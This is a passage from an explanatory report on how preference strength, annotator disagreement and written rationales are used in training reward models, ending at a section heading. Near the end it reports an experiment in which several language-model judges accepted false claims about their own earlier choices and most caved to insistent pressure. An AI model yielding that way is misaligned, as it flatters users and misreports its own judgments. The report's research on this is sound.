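For each grade, the developer chooses $p$, the probability that the preference label is correct. Typical values for four grades are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65. The number $m$ is the preference strength, such as 3 for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better". All of these also work in DPO, where $g$ is the quantity inside the sigmoid.

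In the cleaning-products record, the annotator rated the clear warning "much better" than the refusal, a strength of 3. Suppose the reward model already scores the warning one point higher. The first row below gives the loss for this pair. The other rows give the pull on the scores at this one-point gap and at two other gaps. The pull is how fast the loss falls as the gap widens, and training depends on it rather than on the size of the loss.

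| | Ordinary | Soft label, $p = 0.95$ | Margin, $m = 3$ | Weight, $m = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at a gap of 1 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| Pull at a gap of 1 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Pull at a gap of 3 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Pull at a gap of −3 (wrong order) | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 2.86 |

A soft label sets a target for the predicted probability that people prefer one answer to another, as in WebGPT's treatment of ties and the racing experiment of Kazantzidis and colleagues. The loss is lowest when the gap between the two answers' rewards is 2.9 for a label of $p = 0.95$ and 0.6 for $p = 0.65$, and training narrows any wider gap. The reward model therefore learns how likely people are to prefer the answer.

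As in SafeDPO, a margin trains the reward model to separate the scores by a certain amount, so the gradient is still at half its full strength when the gap is 3. However, the gradient never exceeds 1, so if the reward model scores the worse response far above the better one, a "much better" label corrects it hardly more strongly than a "slightly better" label would.

A weight of 3 has the same effect as putting the pair into the dataset three times. It doesn't require any particular gap between the two responses' scores, but when two pairs push the model in opposite directions, the model tends to follow the one with the stronger preference. Training corrects the model most on strong preferences that it gets wrong. A mistaken "much better" label also counts three times.

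### HelpSteer2-Preference

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) introduced the weighted loss and compared it with the ordinary and margin losses on the same data. The team, mostly at Nvidia, hired annotators through Scale AI to judge pairs of answers to real user prompts. For each pair, three to five annotators rated each answer separately on five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and then picked one of six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". The researchers left out a tie option so that annotators would look harder for small differences. Annotators could reject a pair if both answers were useless.

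The guidelines define each rating by things an annotator can check. "Slightly better" is for differences in clarity, formatting or taste between answers that are equally correct and follow instructions equally well. If everything else is equal, the annotator should prefer the shorter answer. "Much better" applies when only one answer is correct, when only one follows the instructions, or when they differ greatly in readability.

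To combine the ratings for each pair of answers, Wang and colleagues averaged the three closest to each other and rounded the result. They dropped the pair if those three spanned more than two points, which removed 10% of pairs. For example, if four annotators give −3, −1, 2 and 3, with negative numbers favoring the first answer, the closest three are −1, 2 and 3. These span four points, so the pair is dropped. The team also dropped another 22% of pairs because their average rounded to zero, as with −1, −1 and 1. About 70% of the pairs remained, 7,118 in all.

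Agreement, measured with a weighted kappa that penalizes large differences on the scale more than small ones, rose from 0.489 for the raw ratings to 0.843 after the researchers removed outlying ratings and widely spread pairs, and to 0.878 after they removed the averages near zero. Most of this rise is built into the procedure, since removing ratings that disagree raises agreement. The raw 0.489 is therefore the better guide to how consistently people use such a scale.

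The filtering seemed to help training. A reward model trained on the filtered pairs scored 93.7 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The score was 92.7 with the widely spread pairs put back and 92.3 with all the ratings instead of the closest three.

The choice of loss mattered about as much:

| RewardBench score | Ordinary | Margin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
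| Overall | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Ordinary chat | 97.5 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Difficult chat | 80.3 | 78.5 | 83.5 |
| Safety | 90.5 | 94.6 | 93.2 |
| Reasoning | 97.9 | 94.8 | 96.0 |
| Overall, starting from a model trained on helpfulness ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Safety, same starting point | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.3 |

In the safety part of the test, the reward model has to choose between refusing an unsafe request and complying with it. Using preference strength improved the score by 3 to 4 points, even though the dataset contains no unsafe content. But when training started from a model that had already learned from the separate helpfulness ratings, the ordinary loss gave a score of 93.7, and using strength added at most 0.6 points. The ratings of single answers had apparently supplied most of the same benefit.

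Each figure is the best RewardBench result the researchers got for one model across three learning rates and several stopping points. Differences of about a point could partly reflect this selection. The weighted loss still scored higher overall from both starting points, which makes pure luck less likely. A reward model they trained to write out the annotators' justifications scored 88.1, lower than all of these.

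A better reward model is useful only if it leads to a better language model. Wang and colleagues trained language models by DPO with the same three losses and tested them on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The models scored 52.8 with the ordinary loss, 52.6 with the margin and 52.9 with the weight. These scores are statistically indistinguishable, since their 95% intervals extend nearly three points in each direction. The starting model had scored 55.7, so none of the losses helped on this test, although all three improved scores on two others.

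Reinforcement learning with the best reward model, a further adjusted version that scored 94.1 on RewardBench, raised the Arena Hard score to 85.0. That reward model used the weighted loss, but the researchers did not repeat the run with a reward model that ignored preference strength. It is therefore unknown whether the extra point on RewardBench affected the final language model.

### Why Meta dropped the margin

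Meta had introduced the margin loss a year earlier, for Llama 2. Touvron and colleagues tried margins of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0 for the four grades, and a larger set of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The table shows how often the resulting helpfulness reward models chose the same answer as the annotator:

| Annotator's grade | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
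| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gain from the margin was half a point overall and at most 1.6 points on the clearest pairs. The margin also pushed scores toward two extremes, more so when it was large, and Touvron and colleagues warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift. The margin loss rewards wide gaps between scores, and a reward model can widen them by giving most answers either very high or very low scores. Answers of middling quality then become harder to tell apart.

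Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the team saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The improvements probably shrank because a large dataset already contains much of the information that strength ratings add. If someone strongly prefers answer A to C but only slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C, even if nobody has compared them. This inference is valuable when there are few pairs, but Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, and in a dataset of that size other annotators will have compared many answers like B and C directly. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) also reports that the ordinary loss performed best overall in tests of several losses that act on the gap between scores.

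Meta still asked Llama 3's annotators to rate the strength of their preferences on four grades, and it trained only on pairs where they had chosen "significantly better" or "better". By contrast, Stiennon and colleagues had found in their work on summaries that dropping low-confidence labels from the training data made results worse. They had far fewer comparisons than Meta and so had less data to spare.

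Filtering by preference strength becomes more expensive as models improve. During the Llama 2 project, the share of pairs that annotators marked "negligibly better / unsure" rose sharply because both answers were increasingly good. A developer who filters out these pairs therefore pays for more judgments without using them in training. A margin also helps less, since it is zero for pairs in the lowest grade.

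### Whether "much better" means the same to everyone

All of these methods depend on a grade meaning roughly the same thing wherever it appears. The grades are at least in the right order, since Touvron and colleagues report that people agree more often on pairs with stronger preferences and that their reward models are more accurate on them. But the same grade can differ in reliability from one task to another. On pairs marked "significantly better", the safety reward model matched the annotator's choice 94% of the time on safety data, while the helpfulness model matched it 81% of the time on helpfulness data. A soft label of 0.95 for both tasks would probably be too confident for helpfulness.

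A developer can check this by having a second person judge a sample of pairs from each grade. If the second person chooses the same answer as the first in only 80% of "much better" pairs, a soft label of 0.95 is too high for that grade. Few published values of $p$ or $m$ seem to be based on such a check. Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose these values by intuition and must retune them whenever the scale changes.

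Their alternative is to learn the boundaries between grades from the data. Suppose the scale has a tie in the middle and two grades on each side. The reward model learns four thresholds, which divide the possible gaps into five intervals. The probability that an annotator picks a grade with lower threshold $a$ and upper threshold $b$ is

$$P = \sigma(b - g) - \sigma(a - g)$$

With thresholds of −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, a score gap of 1 gives a 27% chance of "much better", 35% of "slightly better" and 20% of a tie. The remaining 18% is split between the grades that favor the other answer. Training adjusts scores and thresholds together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible. If annotators give "much better" freely, training lowers the top threshold, so nobody has to decide in advance how large a gap the grade represents.

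Afsharrad and colleagues report that this method matches or beats the hand-set versions on several benchmarks. On new pairs, its predicted grade was within one step of the annotator's about 85% of the time. But the formula uses the same thresholds for every annotator, so it can't account for the difference between someone who says "much better" about everything and someone who almost never does.

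Detailed guidelines, like those for HelpSteer2-Preference, reduce these differences between people, but they also change what the rating measures. In one of Nvidia's published examples, an answer is rated "much better" partly because the other answer, which also made false statements about respiration, labelled its list with capital letters when the user had asked for lower case. Under the same rules, an answer with a dangerous error about drug doses would lose by the same 3 points. Preference strength in this dataset mostly reflects which kind of rule an answer breaks rather than how much harm it could do, so a developer needs a severity level to measure potential harm.

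### Strength from agreement

In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) group the response pairs that each annotator judged and rank them by preference strength within the group, which avoids comparing ratings between annotators. The reward model learns to reproduce this ranking, so a person's "significantly better" only has to indicate a stronger preference than the same person's "slightly better".

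For a group of two pairs, with gap $g_1$ for the stronger preference and $g_2$ for the weaker, the probability of the correct ranking is

$$P = \frac{e^{g_1}}{e^{g_1} + e^{g_2} + 1} \cdot \frac{e^{g_2}}{e^{g_2} + 1}$$

and the loss is $-\log P$. The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary pair with a gap of zero, which always ranks last. It makes the model learn that both gaps should be positive. With gaps of 2 and 1 the loss is 0.72. If the model has them the wrong way round, at 1 and 2, both answers that the annotator preferred still win, but the loss is 1.53. For a group with only one pair, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

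Kaufmann and colleagues tested three measures of preference strength on MultiPref: the annotator's stated grade, the annotator's response time, and how many of the four annotators agreed. They trained a reward model with each measure 30 times, using different splits of the data, and compared it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark with a reward model trained on choices alone.

Stated strength improved the score by 0.6 points, which is well within chance ($p = 0.414$). Agreement improved it by 3.0 points. Response time did not help, although people tend to answer faster when a choice is easy, and simulated response times had worked well in the researchers' earlier tests. MultiPref's form also asked for strength, reasons and separate judgments on several qualities, so the recorded time probably depends more on filling out the form than on how easy the choice was.

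The weak result for stated strength may partly reflect the scale, which has only two grades, and a group is useful only if it contains both. The ratings are also noisy. But agreement among annotators has a more basic advantage. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between two scores represents only the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other. For two recipes that differ only by a spelling mistake, the gap should be large, even though every annotator would call the difference slight. Agreement directly estimates the probability that the reward model is trained to predict. Stated strength is evidence about that probability only because annotators usually agree more easily on large differences.

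The reward model trained with agreement matched the ordinary one's final RewardBench 2 score using about 30% fewer pairs. A developer who collects one judgment on each of 10,000 pairs could use 7,000 pairs with agreement, but at four judgments each, they would pay for 28,000 judgments instead of 10,000.

Collecting several judgments per pair is a poor use of money if judgments are the main expense and new prompts are easy to get. It makes more sense when prompts are scarce, as with expert questions or attacks that took someone hours to devise, or when the developer already collects several judgments as a quality check. The experiment also doesn't compare four judgments on each of 7,000 pairs with one judgment on each of 28,000, which is the comparison that matters most for a fixed budget. Stiennon and colleagues faced the same choice and mostly preferred more pairs.

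### Disputed pairs

When annotators disagree or report low confidence, a developer can drop the pair as noise or keep it as a record of real disagreement. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied why annotators disagree, using individual judgments from MultiPref and from HelpSteer2, the set of single-answer ratings that Nvidia collected alongside its preferences. They restored pairs that Nvidia had excluded for high disagreement. Annotators preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even excluding cases where everyone's preference was slight.

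The researchers then read samples of these disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, often more than one per pair:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| The prompt has several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One answer refuses for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
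| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from people's preferences, not careless work. For example, someone who asks whether gold or silver makes a better gift may want 50 words or 350. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the response pairs themselves, without asking the annotators, and agreed with each other only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6). Still, length and format come up so often that carelessness can't explain most of the disputes.

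In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. If only one person judges each pair, neither a strength rating nor a confidence rating will reveal this disagreement. A filter like Llama 3's would keep these pairs because the preference is strong, and a weighted loss would give extra weight to that one annotator's preference.

Ordinary reward models also fail to detect such disputes. Zhang and colleagues trained several and found that the gap between the two answers' scores was about as large on disputed pairs as on pairs where people agreed. The gap identified disputed pairs no better than chance, even when the models were trained on every annotator's choice rather than only the majority's. With one score per answer, a small gap can mean either that everyone finds the answers equal or that half the annotators strongly prefer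 one and half the other.

Their alternative reward model predicts an average score and a spread for each answer. It counts a difference of less than 0.5 between two answers' scores as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Suppose answer A averages one point more than B, and their scores vary independently. If each has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model predicts that 92% of annotators will slightly prefer A. If each has a standard deviation of 1.5, it predicts that 41% will significantly prefer A and 12% will significantly prefer B.

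Training uses each annotator's strength rating to fit these percentages. Bare choices wouldn't be enough, because with only two options a divided vote looks the same whether people feel strongly or not. The new model chose the preferred answer as often as an ordinary one (66% on MultiPref for both). It was better at identifying disputed pairs but still far from reliable, scoring 0.62 compared with 0.46 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) goes further by predicting a probability for every possible rating, so the predicted ratings for an answer can have one peak for people who like it and another for those who don't.

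Dropping disputed pairs improved the RewardBench score in Nvidia's results, which suggests that those pairs make clear preferences harder to learn. The score doesn't show whether disputed pairs contain anything worth learning, because RewardBench treats one choice per pair as correct and doesn't penalize a reward model for being overconfident on questions that divide people.

Annotator disagreement matters most for safety when one answer refuses a risky request and the other complies. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge pairs of this kind from MultiPref on which annotators had disagreed. It preferred the compliant answer in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. Tuning a model to score well with such a judge in effect settles the dispute in favor of compliance. Dropping the pairs doesn't resolve it, because users will still make such requests. The developer needs a policy for them,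 and a list of disputed pairs shows which cases it has to cover.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Careless annotators do exist, and counting every vote equally gives them as much influence as careful ones. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, published in July, estimate how reliable each annotator is and use the estimates in DPO. The basic method dates from 1979. It assumes that each pair has a true label (A is better, B is better, or a tie) and that each annotator $j$ has a fixed probability $C^{(j)}_{t,k}$ of answering $k$ when the truth is $t$. If $b_t$ is how common each true label is, then

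$$P(t \mid \text{votes}) \propto b_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_j}$$

where $y_j$ is annotator $j$'s vote. The computer starts with rough guesses and alternates between two steps. It estimates the true labels from the annotators' reliability, then re-estimates their reliability from how often they match those labels.

Suppose two annotators who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. Assume there are no ties and that, before the votes, A and B are equally likely to be the better response. These votes have probability $0.6 \times 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.036$ if A is better and $0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.144$ if B is better. The estimated probability that B is better is therefore 80%, even though most of the annotators chose A.

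The method then weights each remaining pair in the DPO loss by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. In the basic version with four equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88, a 3–1 vote 0.59 and a 2–2 vote 0.50. A divided pair therefore counts more than half as much as a unanimous one, unless the method has classed it as a tie and removed it.

Huang and colleagues used MultiPref to compare the full method with simpler ones on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Both benchmarks measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, and AlpacaEval corrects for answer length.

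| Training | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on majority labels | 43.7% | 35.6% |
| Same, without the least confident pairs | 45.2% | 36.1% |
| Weights only | 42.5% | 35.8% |
| Estimated labels only | 45.4% | 37.5% |
| Estimated labels and weights | 46.6% | 38.3% |

The weights did not help on their own, so most of the gain came from the new labels. These differ from majority labels mainly in having more ties, which make up 29% of MultiPref pairs, up from 12%. Training skips ties, so much of what the method does is remove doubtful pairs. Dropping pairs by the annotators' own confidence ratings, without any statistics, achieved about half the full gain on Arena-Hard but much less on AlpacaEval. The advantage also varied with the model. On Qwen2.5, which was stronger to begin with, the full method raised the AlpacaEval score by about a point but lowered the Arena-Hard score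 from 78.2% to 77.1%.

The method measures annotators' reliability by how well they agree with the estimated truth, which is computed from their votes. It therefore shares a weakness of majority voting. If most annotators misread the instructions in the same way, the few who read them correctly will look unreliable and lose influence. The same happens to people whose values differ from the majority's. Huang and colleagues say the "true" preference is a statistical summary and need not be the single right answer, but the training treats it as if it were. They applied the method only to helpfulness ratings. If applied to safety labels, it could discount the groups whose objections Oesterling and colleagues wanted to preserve.

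Estimating annotator reliability also requires enough judgments from each person. In MultiPref, some of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had labeled very few pairs, so their scores reflect a lack of data more than poor work. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers used each rating's position in the record instead, treating everyone listed third as the same person, for example. Results still improved on most tests, but a developer can't use such an estimate to find out which annotator to retrain. Storing an anonymous number for the annotator with each judgment would have made that possible.

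## Why annotators are asked to explain, and whether the reasons are real

Voting records can show that an annotator often disagrees with the others, but not why. Many developers therefore also ask for a rationale. In the cleaning-products record, the annotator wrote that the user wants to avoid an accident and that the refusal leaves them at risk. That is a good reason to prefer the warning, but it isn't necessarily what made the annotator choose it. They may have picked the longer answer at a glance and thought of the reason afterward, when they had to give one.

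### What developers hope to gain

Some developers ask for rationales because they expect annotators to read the answers more carefully if they have to explain their choice. There is little evidence of this for preference pairs. The best evidence comes from web search, where McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers judge whether pages were relevant to a query. Judgments were more reliable when workers also had to copy out a passage that supported their decision. This may not carry over to preference pairs, because workers had to open the page to copy a passage, but an annotator can write "B is clearer" without rereading either answer.

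Rationales may also help a reviewer settle a dispute. *Cicero* (2018) describes a crowdsourcing system in which workers argue about an answer over several turns. A rationale on an annotation form is less helpful because nobody replies to it, and the reviewer may side with whoever writes better. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people changed their ratings of an answer's plausibility after reading a language model's rationale for it.

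There is some practical evidence that explanations can expose faults in the task itself. When Stiennon and colleagues doubted their annotators' scores for news summaries, they found errors in the reference summaries by reading the annotators' written explanations. Oesterling and colleagues had to infer from patterns in the labels that some DICES raters were judging the user's remarks instead of the chatbot's reply. A note such as "the user is being racist" would probably have revealed the mistake sooner.

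Explanations can also reveal careless work. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) examined CoS-E, a crowdsourced set of explanations for answers to commonsense questions. The misspelled sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" was the explanation for 119 of the 1,221 examples in one part of the data. Software can easily find copying like this, but it has more trouble telling a careless annotator from a careful one who writes very little.

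The most ambitious hope is that rationales will show which values lie behind a choice. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, studied four people who judged how pairs of sentences relate and explained each judgment. A classifier identified the annotator from one label and its explanation 56.5% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing, after the researchers partly removed the influence of the sentences. Accuracy rose to 96.4% when the researchers averaged 50 of a person's annotations.

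Each person's explanations therefore have something stable about them, but much of it may be writing habits rather than values. A classifier that used only stylistic features, such as length and words like "might", was right about single explanations 50.2% of the time.

### Explanations in Community Alignment

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a public preference dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons. Annotators explained their choice in about 100,000 of them (44%). The 3,603 annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and earned between $28 and $90 an hour.

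At each turn of a conversation, annotators chose one of four answers. They were instructed to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. To give them a real choice, the researchers had a model write several answers at once that "represent diverse values". An annotator's explanation is more informative when the answers reflect different values than when they are four versions of the same advice.

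The explanations mainly served as a quality check. Each annotator began with ten practice conversations, in which they had to justify every choice. Annotators worked in groups of 500, and a group could start the main task only after auditors had rated at least 85% of its sampled explanations as medium or high quality. In the main task, the form required an explanation for 28% of annotations. Zhang, Milli and colleagues removed people who repeatedly wrote poor explanations, pasted in text or seemed to be using AI.

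More than 350 annotators were removed after failing several checks. Some of these checks were attention tests in which only one answer was relevant to the prompt, so the total doesn't show how many careless annotators were identified through their explanations. It also doesn't show whether having to explain made the remaining annotators more careful.

About 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, but annotators wrote all the explanations in English so that managers could audit them. An Italian annotator might read four answers in Italian and then explain in a second language why one had a better tone, and some of the reason could be lost in translation. Zhang, Milli and colleagues add that requiring English may have made it harder to recruit people with less education.

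Annotators for Community Alignment explained individual comparisons because a comment on a whole conversation is hard to connect to any one choice. In PRISM, an earlier dataset, people usually gave written feedback at the end of a conversation, such as a complaint that the model never asked them questions. In Community Alignment, one annotator preferred an answer "for its measured advice", a quality that set it apart from the other three. A separate comment on each answer might list good qualities that all four shared. Zhang, Milli and colleagues expect explanations of comparisons to be easier to use in preference training.

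### Different questions bring out different reasons

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had annotators rate single answers from 1 to 7 and separately compare pairs of the same answers, with "equal" as an option. The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences, so that an answer rated 5 beat one rated 4. For 500 pairs, these preferences matched the direct comparisons only 40.6% of the time.

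Most mismatches were mild. In 45% of pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14% they gave opposite winners. Overall agreement was still poor, with a kappa of only about 0.11, because chance alone would produce about 33% agreement given how often each result occurred. Different people seem to have done the two tasks, at least in the published examples, so some of the mismatch is ordinary disagreement between annotators.

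Bansal and colleagues asked annotators to explain a few of their judgments. In one case, annotators who compared two answers preferred the second because it was dense with information, and they found the first dull. Annotators who rated the answers one at a time marked the second down for the same density and for not following the instructions. In another case, the raters rewarded density, while those comparing the answers cared more about accuracy.

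If these explanations are true, annotators weigh qualities differently depending on how the question is asked. The explanations don't support a general rule that comparing leads annotators to favor detail. The inconsistent pairs were closer in quality than the others, and annotators disagreed about them more. Annotators may have had no firm preference, chosen almost at random, and then justified the choice by whatever feature stood out. A few explanations can't rule this out, because they would read much the same either way.

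The form of the question also affected which trained model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained reward models on ratings and on comparisons from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. The model trained on comparisons improved the win rate by 11.2 percentage points when people compared the results, but by only 4.3 points when they rated them.

### Where stated reasons come from

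Psychologists have long doubted that people can observe the causes of their own choices. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked directly whether it had mattered, almost everyone said no.

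In another of their experiments, students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent. Across eight such tests, memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall the word pairs but almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said Tide was the best-known brand, or their mothers used it.

According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their own judgments by looking for a plausible cause, much as an outsider would. Their reports are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. An annotator who rejects an answer for giving a wrong date will therefore probably say so, but one who was swayed by length may not mention it. Length was the most common apparent cause of disagreements in *Diverging Preferences*.

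The stockings experiment is an extreme case because there was no real difference for people to report. Nisbett and Wilson also chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Ericsson and Simon were more optimistic. *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* quotes their 1984 argument that verbal reports should again be treated as a "rich source of data" if researchers combined them with other evidence.

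In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues tested whether people would justify a choice they had not made. They asked people to choose between photographs of faces, secretly swapped the chosen photograph for the other, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. When they missed a swap, they gave detailed, confident reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. Johansson and Hall called this effect choice blindness. In later work on moral questions, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes to their answers.

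### Explaining a choice they had not made

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, March 2026) applied this method to preference annotation. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. After some of the choices, they saw a new page with one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. On four of each person's 20 trials, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

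Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none of their four. The explanations for unreported swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so a developer could not have found them with a simple check on length or speed.

Wu also had language models sort the explanations by the answer they described, then checked the results by hand:

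| What the explanation described | Share of 200 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| The answer the person had chosen | 34.5% | Praise for detail about Columbus that only the chosen answer contained |
| The answer the person had rejected | 21.0% | Praise for a list of steps that only the rejected answer contained |
| Neither in particular | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

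In one case, a participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then displayed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet. The participant called this second answer "specific and accurate".

The table shows a weaker result than the 91% suggests. The clearest evidence of invented reasons is the 21% of explanations that praised the rejected answer. Another 34.5% described the answer the person had actually chosen. These people may have sensed that something was wrong, or written from memory without reading the page. Some participants also noticed more than they reported, since nine who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterward.

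Ordinary annotation forms do not deceive people about their choices, and many keep both answers on the screen. Wu's page showed only one answer, without the label A or B, so participants had little to check it against. Wu acknowledges that this limits how directly the result applies to professional work. The experiment shows that people can write a convincing reason for a choice they did not make. It does not estimate how often annotators' normal explanations are false, and it does not mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong.

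The experiment suggests that rationales could help reveal errors in the recorded choices. If a software error reversed those choices, about 43% of explanations like these would either report the problem or describe the wrong answer. A reviewer who compared the explanations with both answers would soon see a pattern. According to Wu, one such error, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, affected which answer counted as preferred in nearly half of all examples, and people found it only by inspecting the data months after release.

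Many developers now use language models as judges, and Wu ran a similar test on 15 models. Each model chose an answer and gave its reasons, and Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer. Nine models almost always corrected this false claim. The other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When the models had given only a choice, without reasons, four of the 15 accepted the claim significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

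Written reasons apparently helped some models by giving them an earlier text to check the claim against. The reasons helped much less against open pressure. When Wu stated the model's choice correctly but insisted that the other answer was better, the typical model gave in 91% of the time.

### Errors on close pairs

Wu tested how wrong labels affect training by randomly reversing some of the preferences in the Helpful and Harmless data, then training reward models with 86 million and two billion parameters on it. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between preferred and rejected answers. The larger model's gap halved when 33% were reversed.

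Reversing labels only slightly lowered accuracy, the usual measure. The smaller model's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed and by 4.5 with 30% reversed. But with 30% reversed, the model ordered about 20% of the test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. A developer who looked only at accuracy could easily miss this change, particularly without such a model for comparison.

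Which labels were wrong mattered even more. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, this time choosing the pairs with either the widest or the narrowest score gaps. Reversing the wide-gap pairs left most of the signal in place, and the smaller model ordered 23% of test pairs differently. When the narrow-gap pairs were reversed instead, the signal was nearly destroyed in both models, and the smaller one ordered 40% of test pairs differently. Reversing half of all labels at random, which leaves nothing to learn, raised that figure only to 44%.

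This is surprising, because under the Bradley-Terry formula a pair that the model orders wrongly by a wide margin changes the scores most. Wu suggests that a reward model learns mostly from close pairs, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. The dataset has no ratings of preference strength, so "close" presumably means close in a reward model's scores, and these may not be the pairs that people found difficult.

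Wu argues that annotators are most likely to lose track of their choice on close pairs, so their errors would occur where they do the most harm. The evidence comes from the language models, which accepted false claims more often when their preference was weak. A preference counted as weak if the model had disagreed with the dataset's human label, which is only a rough measure. If people behave the same way, a developer should collect repeated judgments on close pairs and review those pairs carefully, even though a mistake there looks less serious.

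Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were reversed, a model trained on the original labels rated the chosen answers no better than random ones. The damaged model's own scores still rose as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who relied on them would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

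### Reasons before or after the choice

People who explain a choice afterward can fit their reasons to it. Asking for the reasons first avoids this, but it can change the choice itself. In Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts' ranking (a correlation of 0.11) than students who did not (0.55).

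In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some gave reasons, and others rated every feature of every course. Both groups made choices further from expert opinion than students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that giving reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many features makes the options seem more alike. The second effect could be a problem for long annotation forms like WebGPT's.

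The jam result has weaknesses. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* points out that most students tasted all five jams before writing any reasons, so they may have been remembering the tastes poorly. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons right after each jam and agreed with the experts more, but five people are too few to prove anything. Taste is also hard to put into words without training.

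Annotators can reread the answers while they write, and text is easier to describe than the taste of jam. When they judge accuracy, looking for reasons means checking an answer's claims, which should improve their judgment. The risk is greater for poems, humor or comforting messages, where an annotator may favor the answer whose merits are easiest to name. Even then, a shift away from expert opinion is an error only if the developer wants expert opinion rather than to learn what ordinary users enjoy.

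Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that people who have thought about their reasons might end up with better-informed attitudes. They still expect such reflection to do harm in some cases, because people often form satisfactory preferences without it.

Some datasets contain reasons for choices the annotators never made. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (2023) notes that the makers of rationale datasets typically give annotators the correct label and ask them to justify it. This resembles Wu's experiment, but without the deception. In the paper's study, annotators chose their labels and then marked each word whose removal would make them less confident. These marks are easier to test than free-text reasons, because a researcher can delete the words and ask the annotator again.

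When annotators read someone else's reasons before deciding, their own explanations may partly repeat those reasons. This is a risk for PKU-SafeRLHF, whose annotators read GPT-4's analysis first.

None of these experiments directly compares the two orders on preference pairs. Wu recommends that annotators state their criteria before they commit to an answer. A developer could also have annotators choose, explain, and then confirm or change their choice. If the developer recorded both choices, they could see how often explaining changes a judgment and on which kinds of prompt.

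### Whether there is a preference to explain

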